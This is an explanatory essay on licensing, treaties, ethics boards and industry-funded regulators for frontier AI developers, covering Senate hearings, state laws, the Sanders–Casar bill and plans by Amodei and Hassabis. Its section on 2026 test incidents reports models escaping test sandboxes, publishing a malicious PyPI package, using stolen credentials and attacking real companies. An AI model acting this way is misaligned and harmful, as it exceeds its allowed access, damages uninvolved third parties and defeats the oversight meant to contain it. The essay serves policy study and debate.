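# Licensing bodies, global treaties and compulsory ethics boards: proposals for outside control of frontier AI developers

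## What are the three proposals, and why do people want outside checks on AI developers?

A small number of companies build the most capable AI systems, and they mostly decide for themselves whether a new system is safe enough to finish, use and sell. Since about 2023, academics, legislators and some of the companies' own executives have proposed giving others a say in those decisions. Most of the proposals are of three kinds: licences that developers would have to obtain from an outside body, treaties in which states agree to limit what anyone may build, and ethics boards that the law would require each company to have.

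The proposals concern frontier models, which the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), describes as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because this definition is relative, the frontier models of 2023 no longer qualify. A frontier developer is an organization that trains such models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have the clearest lead, and Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also compete.

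A moving definition is awkward to put in a statute. Legislators have mostly reached for training compute instead, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, often written in FLOP (floating-point operations). For large language models there is a standard estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter, which gives the six. A model with 10^12 parameters and 2 × 10^13 training tokens needs about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. This is just above the 10^26 threshold set by California, New York and Illinois, but training the same model on 1.6 × 10^13 tokens would put it just below.

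The estimate covers only the original training run. California's law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the threshold after its first training ends (*California SB 53 September 2025*, in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation, 2025). Compute is attractive as a measure mainly because a developer can work it out before training starts, but it tracks how much effort went into a model and only loosely what the model can do.

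A safety framework is a developer's own written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months.

### Who would check, at what stage, and with what power

Under a licensing scheme, a developer would need permission before it trained, used or released a frontier model. Proposals usually give the licensing role to a government agency, but some give it to an industry-funded standards body, and others, such as the FRONTIER Act, a 2026 bill in Congress, rely on private verifiers licensed by the government. The licensing body could refuse a licence or revoke one later. A developer that went ahead without a licence would be breaking the law even if no one was harmed.

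Under a treaty, states would do the checking, or an international agency would do it for them. A treaty could also take effect earliest of the three, because states can agree to limit training runs, or the chips that make them possible, before a dangerous model exists. It could stop a project only indirectly, since each government would have to restrain the companies on its own territory, and the other parties would have to decide what to do about a government that failed to. The attraction is that a treaty could cover developers in countries with no licensing scheme, which another country's licence would not affect.

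An ethics board would sit inside the company or close to it, and could review decisions from the choice of a research project to release. Its legal powers would determine what it could stop. A board with a veto can halt a launch, but an advisory board can only object and perhaps publish its objection. Making boards compulsory would at least prevent a company from dissolving one it found inconvenient.

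All three proposals would impose controls before harm occurs. The familiar alternative is liability, under which a company acts as it sees fit and pays if it injures someone. Liability leaves harmless projects alone and doesn't require the government to predict which models are dangerous. But it deters a company only if victims can prove what caused their injuries and the company can afford the damages. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The more the harm exceeds those figures, the less adequate a lawsuit seems as a remedy. Much of the disagreement over licensing is about how likely such events are, and someone who thinks them very unlikely will reasonably prefer to rely on the courts.

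### The 2023 Senate hearing

The modern debate goes back to May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete rules. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman first proposed an agency that would license work on models above a given level of capability and could withdraw the licence from a developer that broke the safety rules. His second proposal was safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet. His third was audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

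Altman was less sure which models should require a license. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that a compute threshold would be easiest, but that he preferred one based on capabilities. He gave two examples off the cuff: the ability to manipulate people's beliefs and the ability to help create novel biological agents. He also said that he wanted a licensing agency for later models and that the models of the day did not need one.

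Gary Marcus, a professor and critic of the industry, wanted something closer to drug regulation. Developers would have to show in a safety review why a product's benefits outweigh its harms before releasing it widely, and a monitoring agency could recall products afterwards. Senator Lindsey Graham argued that AI developers should need permission in advance, as anyone building a nuclear reactor does. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed that a new agency was necessary, but when Graham pressed her, she acknowledged that some tools might "potentially" need a licence.

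The other two kinds of proposal were also represented at the hearing. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* quotes Altman as saying that the US should go first but that "to be effective we do need something global", and the law firm Pillsbury noted calls for an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Montgomery sat on IBM's internal AI ethics board.

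Altman's position had shifted by May 2025, when he returned to the Senate and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). By the autumn of 2026, the leaders of the major developers were calling for both a slowdown and government regulation, according to *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026). Because these positions change, executives' support for regulation in any given year seems to be weak evidence for or against it.

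### Promises under competition

Marcus told the senators that the big technology companies' preferred plan "boils down to trust us". Supporters of outside checks argue that this plan is structurally weak because the people who judge whether a model is safe work for the company that profits from releasing it, competitors are moving fast, and some of the people a mistake would hurt are not customers and never agreed to the risk.

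Anthropic's experience is the best test of the point about competition, because the company had made an unusually strong promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The company dropped that unilateral commitment on February 24, 2026. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

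The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds published safety goals that are explicitly nonbinding, reports on overall risk every three to six months, and outside review of those reports in certain circumstances. Anthropic's version history shows three more revisions by May 26.

This supports the claim that voluntary promises give way under competition, but it is weaker support for licensing than it first appears, because competition was only part of the explanation. Anthropic (2026) also reported that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies finished only after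 stronger models had appeared. A licensing agency would face the same problem. Anthropic also argued that some safeguards are out of reach for any single company, citing a RAND report's judgement that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". That argument points towards some kind of government involvement.

### The 2026 test incidents

The evidence on harm to third parties comes from the companies' own safety testing. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own past test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems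 of three organisations.

The tests were hacking exercises with fictional targets. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured environment gave them access. In one case Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. The model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real firm that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application before concluding that the target was real and stopping. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had noticed anything.

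Anthropic's assessment of these events matters as much as the events themselves. In July it said they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that account in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points within the transcript and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers now attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and acknowledged that they had no warning of misalignment this severe from their pre-release audits.

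The September account also added a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic's first search had missed the relevant transcripts, and staff found them while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator that had agreed to investigate. This discovery is small, but it is the most direct evidence here for outside checks. However, Anthropic had searched voluntarily, published the results and corrected itself within two months. The damage was limited, and the models ran without the safeguards included in the public versions. An outside partner, the testing company Irregular, had also built the faulty environment, so involving outsiders does not guarantee care.

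These were tests of the kind that developers run before release, so a licence that governed only release would have come too late to prevent them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a further case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, this time during testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the model internet access.

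### Are existing law and voluntary commitments enough?

Montgomery gave one version of the opposing case in 2023. She argued that AI is a tool and that the law should regulate its uses according to their risk, with stricter rules for elections than for less sensitive uses. She said existing regulators already had authority in their own fields, and waiting for a new agency would delay action on present problems. She also supported making companies liable when they fail to take reasonable care. Senator Chris Coons replied that the existing regulators lacked resources and many of the powers they needed, and she agreed. Kennedy worried that a Congress that did not understand the technology might regulate it enthusiastically but badly.

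Voluntary commitments have also produced some results. Anthropic says its policy led it to build filters against chemical and biological misuse, which it activated in May 2025, and other companies adopted similar measures. The frameworks then became a model for legislation. Whether that legislation fills the gap depends on what it requires.

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold, poses systemic risk, and its developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer or order a model off the market, but developers don't need approval before releasing a model.

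The American state laws concentrate on disclosure. All three apply their main duties to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) sets out the New York rules as amended in March. Illinois followed in July with a requirement for annual independent audits, the first in any state according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The start dates below come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

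| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Safety approval before release | No | No | No |

In each state, the developer writes its own framework. California sets no minimum level of safety for the framework, and a company may change it as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that no law on the books requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. That is true of the state laws, but too sweeping if it includes Europe. The reporting duties have gaps too. California's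 definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers death, injury or catastrophic harm, though it also includes models that deceive their own developer in ways that raise catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, the four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed would probably not have counted.

None of the state laws is a licence, and the closest thing to one in the United States has been the federal government's ad hoc interventions in model releases in 2026. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement and have paid a fee. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact details, and the agency that receives it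 cannot refuse it on safety grounds. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The heaviest penalty in the text, for repeat violations of the main duties, is $3 million, which is 0.6 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company those duties cover.

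## What would a developer have to do to get a licence?

Unlike the Illinois agency, a licensing body could refuse permission on safety grounds. A licence could cover the developer as an organisation, a particular training run, or the release of a finished model.

Licensing a developer is like chartering a bank. The regulator examines the company's staff, security and procedures, and the company may then operate until the regulator finds a reason to step in. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed something close to this in September 2023. Under their framework, an independent oversight body would license companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models or AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that details a licensing scheme, quotes the main conditions. A company would need programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing,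 data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit applicants. The framework was an outline and did not specify how good the test results would have to be.

The main reason for licensing individual releases is that a company with excellent procedures can still produce a dangerous model. Markus Anderljung and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), thought a release licence was the closest match to practice in other high-risk industries. They doubted it would be enough, because someone could steal or leak a model before its release, so they suggested adding a development licence. They also thought that the models of 2023 did not justify the burden of licensing, and that governments should begin with safety standards and requirements for developers to register and report.

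Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, would start licensing earlier still, at the data centre. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to release it. Smith also describes a simpler system, in which the developer needs only a licence to release the model, granted partly on the basis of how it was trained. This would reduce paperwork, but the regulator might not learn of poor security until after someone had stolen the model.

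### One model's path through the process

No single proposal covers every stage of licensing, but parts of different proposals fit together reasonably well. Suppose a company wants to train a model using 3 × 10^26 operations.

The developer would first register, telling the regulator who owns it, where its data centres are and who is responsible for safety. It would also have to show that it can protect the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone would need to run a copy. The precautions Smith lists include limits on access to the weights, programmes against insider threats and protections built into the hardware.

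The company then notifies the regulator of the training run, stating the planned compute, the location and the capabilities it expects, and includes a risk assessment. Because the model doesn't exist yet, the company has to extrapolate from smaller ones, and it should commit in advance to stopping if tests give certain results. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from a campaign group, would also require a procedure for shutting the model down. If the regulator is satisfied, training begins. The company keeps testing at intervals, since a dangerous ability may appear during the run.

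Outside evaluators examine the finished model. They need a version without its usual safeguards to measure what the model can do, and the version meant for customers to measure how much of that a user could access. There is disagreement about how much such tests can prove.

The developer next writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, the developer might claim that releasing the model won't help an amateur make a biological weapon because the model lacks the necessary knowledge, and offer test results as evidence. If the model has the knowledge, the argument has to rest on the safeguards, and the developer needs to show how they held up when skilled people tried to defeat them. The regulator then has to find the weakest step in the argument.

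The regulator can then approve the release, refuse it or attach conditions. It might let customers use the model through the company's servers but forbid the company to publish the weights. After release, the company watches for dangerous use, reports incidents and comes back for another review if it makes the model substantially more capable.

If something goes badly wrong, the regulator withdraws the licence and the company switches the model off. This works only while the company controls every copy. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them, so permission to publish weights cannot in practice be reversed. A sensible regulator would therefore want stronger evidence before granting it.

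### How well does the comparison with drugs hold up?

*Certified Safe* would require only the largest projects to get two approvals, one before large-scale training and another before deployment. It calls this approval regulation, under which a firm may not sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator has accepted experimental evidence that it is safe. The best-known example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

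A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results, and may begin trials 30 days later unless the agency objects. The trials grow from a few dozen volunteers to several hundred and often a few thousand. But the company can't sell the drug until the FDA has reviewed the results and approved it.

Lawmakers would face the same choice in licensing AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan to require that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, test models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. If a release needed approval instead, an understaffed agency would hold up safe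 models along with dangerous ones. People who expect catastrophic accidents would rather make developers wait than let them release models before testing is finished.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the industry, instead valued the approval process in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) largely for the information companies have to produce to pass. This seems right, and that information would be valuable even if the regulator refused very few models.

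The comparison is weaker in other respects. A drug is a fixed substance that the FDA approves for particular conditions, so the agency can weigh its benefits against its side effects in a known group of patients. A general-purpose model has no such list of uses, and its developer may update it every few weeks. Participants in drug trials have also agreed to the risk, whereas Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests. *Certified Safe* lists the difficulty of specifying when a model is ready to deploy among the main obstacles to its own scheme, along with unreliable experiments and developers who deploy without permission.

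### The strictest versions

ControlAI proposes an independent agency, funded by fees and led by a panel of commissioners drawn in roughly equal numbers from the two main parties. Developers would need a training licence for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Companies that build products on a licensed model would need an application licence, and would have to state the product's purpose and sector. A product very similar to an approved one would get automatic approval. A separate board could order developers to shut down a dangerous model.

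The plan's third licence has a surprisingly low threshold, covering data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, reach it. At that speed, a data centre would take 10^25 / 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, or more than three years, to train a model that needs a training licence. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its reporting threshold for computing clusters a thousand times higher. A low threshold makes it harder to spread a large job over many small sites, but it would also cover universities and ordinary businesses.

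ControlAI would ban AI systems of any size that can surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape their designated environments, or improve and develop other AI systems. Taken literally, the last ban would outlaw much of what frontier developers now do, since they use AI in their own research.

A bill in Congress goes about as far. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026, which would ban anyone from building or deploying superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

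An earlier summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Under that wording, a court could plausibly have found some existing models illegal. Even under the later wording, someone would have to decide how to count domains and which humans to compare the system with.

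The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules, so a president or Congress could prolong it by failing to fill posts.

Under the bill, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI after the pause, according to Stan. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the company would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that it would also have to give the department complete access to its digital and physical infrastructure, and that the department could move the threshold as technology advanced.

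A further ban covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call describes as including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Any model that writes fluently can write a convincing lie, so few current chatbots would pass unless the department defined deception narrowly.

The sponsors present the bill's requirements as a way to make companies keep their promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic promising to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous, and says none has taken meaningful steps to back this up. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would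 direct the government to seek an agreement, but the pause would not depend on reaching one.

When the bill appeared, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January, when unfinished bills lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Wilkins thought the bill was gaining support but that more moderate Democrats might not back it, and President Trump could still veto it.

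### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a less drastic plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on November 30, 2026. He wants AI development to slow down, but he considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the main duties. A developer would have to assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the model for biological, cybersecurity, loss-of-control and other dangers. Evaluators embedded in the company would have roughly the same access as an employee. The government could block a model's release, or its internal training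 or use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable, but only through a defined administrative process.

The power over training is new. In June, Anthropic asked Congress for independent testing and for authority to block or delay *deployments*, according to Quartz (2026). The November plan would still give developers more freedom than the Sanders–Casar bill. Under the plan, developers would have to submit to tests but could apparently go ahead unless the government stepped in, whereas the bill would make them wait for approval.

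Amodei also wants to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to help develop its successors. This would give people time to find faults in the model before it influenced the next one. If each generation had to help build the next, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year and a 60-day wait about six, compared with 26 under Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days. The rule's effect would depend heavily on how it defined "significantly greater capabilities", since a developer could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

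Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers the plan a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which a domestic law could not deliver while China continued. If that timescale is right, a wait of two or three months would achieve very little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that things will turn out well if everyone does their job.

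### Making a licence stick

Fines are the usual penalty, and their effect depends on the size of the company. Hawley and Blumenthal turned part of their framework into a bill in 2025. The bill, as published on congress.wiki, forbids anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without meeting its duties, and sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. Over a year, the minimum fine would come to $365 million, which is 73 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue but under 1 per cent for one with $50 billion. The duties are to take part in a federal testing programme and hand over information, so poor test results would not in themselves prevent a release.

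The Sanders–Casar bill relies on harsher penalties. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Wilkins also mentions ten-year bans on working in the industry. Prison terms and industry bans might deter employees who would never personally pay a company's fine.

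Penalties apply only after a violation, and only if someone notices it. A regulator could also act through the companies that supply computing power. Under ControlAI's scheme, data centres would have to track their hardware and check their customers' identities. A cloud provider can see when a customer rents thousands of chips for months, and could refuse the job unless the customer showed a licence. This would not reach developers that own their data centres unless the law covered those centres too.

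The most ambitious idea is to build the licence into the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, describes a version called offline licensing. The regulator writes a short message containing the chip's identity and an allowance of operations, and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. The chip holds a matching public key, which can be used to check the signature but not to forge one. The chip counts its operations and slows down or stops when the allowance runs out. The owner must then apply for another.

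A single chip cannot detect the size of the job it is part of. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly what an H100 achieves in training, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. Reaching 10^25 operations takes about 290,000 chip-days, which could mean 10,000 chips working together for 29 days or the same chips serving thousands of unrelated customers. Kulp and colleagues therefore also considered limiting the fast connections between chips, so that each chip could exchange data at full speed only with a small approved group of chips. Large training runs depend on those connections, while most other work needs them much less.

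Manufacturers would have to build such controls into new chips, and existing chips would remain in use for years. Owners with physical access might disable the counter, and anyone who stole the regulator's key could issue unlimited licences or cut off other people's chips. These seem to be good reasons to add chip licences to a licensing law later, rather than make its first version depend on them.

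### What a compute threshold misses

All these schemes need a way to decide who must apply, and most start with training compute. Only a handful of models were once trained with more than 10^25 operations, but the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 by June 2025. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more developers whose models are well behind the frontier, and a licensing agency would spend its time on them.

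The opposite error, exempting a dangerous model, is worse. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a capability that first required 10^26 operations would require only 10^25 after about 27 months, because a tenfold reduction takes log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 halvings. A model with the same dangerous ability would then need no licence under a 10^26 threshold.

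DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024, is a good example. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, and its training data came to 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard estimate therefore gives

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

operations, a third of the 10^25 threshold, for a model that competed with the best of its day. A careless regulator who put all 671 billion parameters into the formula would get about 6 × 10^25 and reach the opposite conclusion about whether it needed a licence.

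Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. Davidson and colleagues, in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), reviewed techniques such as giving a model access to tools or having it produce several answers and choose the best. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. When a technique required further training, it typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original run. Counting later training towards the threshold, as California does, therefore usually adds little to the total, and it leaves out improvements that come from tools or from letting a model work longer on each question.

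Some remedies change the compute threshold or allow exceptions to it. The Sanders–Casar bill would let the department change the threshold, and Biden's order set one of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which can be dangerous at a much smaller size. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. Other remedies take the company's finances into account. Anthropic's June proposal, as Quartz reports it, would cover developers that have trained a model above 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. This spares small firms and academic groups, but because it keeps the compute test, it still wouldn't cover an efficient model like DeepSeek-V3.

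The capability threshold that Altman preferred in 2023 would address the problem most directly, but a regulator has to grant or refuse a training licence before there is a model to test. A workable law would probably use planned compute and spending to decide who must apply before training, and tests to decide who needs permission to release. It would still miss a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply and didn't test it.

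## Could a body funded by the AI industry do the licensing?

A licensing agency would need people who can test frontier models, and AI companies pay such people far more than governments do. One solution is to make the industry fund its own regulator, as American stockbrokers have done since 1939. Proposals to do this for AI are usually modeled on the stockbrokers' current regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

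### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation funded by its members' fees (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). It writes rules for brokerage firms, inspects the firms and licenses their staff. Its power comes from a federal law requiring nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. FINRA can fine or suspend a member and bar individuals from the industry, and a firm it expels generally has to close. According to FINRA (2026), money from fines stays outside its operating budget and can be used only in restricted ways, which gives it less reason to fine firms for income.

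The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. Most changes to FINRA's rules need the SEC's approval, but fee changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them (SEC, 2026). A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. According to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government That Isn't* (2026), the government rarely uses its veto over such private regulators. That could mean the SEC is lax, or that FINRA avoids filing rules it expects the SEC to reject.

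FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) describes a board of 22 to 25 members. Ten seats go to the industry, one to FINRA's chief executive and the rest to "public" governors. The FINRA board, rather than the public or the government, appoints these public governors from candidates put forward by its nominating committee.

The public majority dates from a scandal. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market rarely quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. FINRA's predecessor owned Nasdaq and was supposed to police it. In 1996 the SEC found that the predecessor had failed to do so and that the dealers had exercised undue influence over it. The SEC ordered it to include independent public representatives in its governance.

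On November 2, 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to reverse its public-majority rule and let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two seats, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). Its reasons are that it gave up Nasdaq in 2006 and that professional staff now control enforcement decisions. The SEC has proposed taking over a database of trades that 29 exchanges and associations run jointly, and paying for it with money from Congress instead of the industry (Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026)). So a law that set up an AI regulator "like FINRA" would still have to settle whether industry or public governors hold the majority.

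### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version on July 14, 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. An American standards body, overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by the industry, would test frontier models before release.

The body would define frontier models by their scores on a set of benchmarks, and it would keep revising the set. This definition could include an efficient model like DeepSeek-V3, which a compute threshold misses. The scheme could cover models from any country, including those whose weights anyone can download. It would exempt anything that scores below the cutoff, such as most work by start-ups and universities.

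At first, developers would voluntarily share their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. It would also look for signs of deception and attempts to bypass safety guardrails, and check whether the model reasons in text that people can read. It might update the tests every quarter. Developers would help write the early tests, but Hassabis wants the body eventually to have its own tests that companies haven't seen, because a developer that knows the tests can train its model to pass them.

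Once the process had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass it before anyone could deploy the model in the United States. The body would then, in effect, be issuing release licences. The essay doesn't specify who would decide that the process had met this standard, or how many board seats the companies would get. It does reserve seats for independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

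The scheme would license only the release of models, so it would do little about dangers that arise earlier, such as the break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests. Hassabis does mention that the body could have one much stronger power, which is to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the situation became serious enough.

### What the government did with the idea

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running "before year-end" and that the administration's response had been "very positive" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the plan.

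Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already helped develop a similar plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, and President Trump had not yet seen it. AI companies wanted more predictable treatment after the government's improvised interventions in June, and banks wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking. Both industries would have helped set the standards. But it was unclear what the regulator would test, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do. The SEC is an odd choice to oversee such a body, since it has no particular expertise in biological weapons or in how models behave.

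Officials circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but by late August it had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

What came instead, on September 29, was a voluntary pact called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

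- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

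The first layer is broader than Hassabis's review because it covers training. Otherwise the accord is much weaker. It has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) points out. It also doesn't set up a common inspector, so each company would presumably choose its own auditor. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and according to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

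Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, credited the president with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In early December 2026, the administration still had not created the standards body that Hassabis had hoped would open that year.

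### Speed, expertise and money

In a conversation published by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis asked for regulation that is "fleet-footed" enough to keep pace with the technology. A private body can hire at market salaries and buy computing time without waiting for Congress to pass a budget. It can also borrow engineers from the companies, which know the most about testing their own models.

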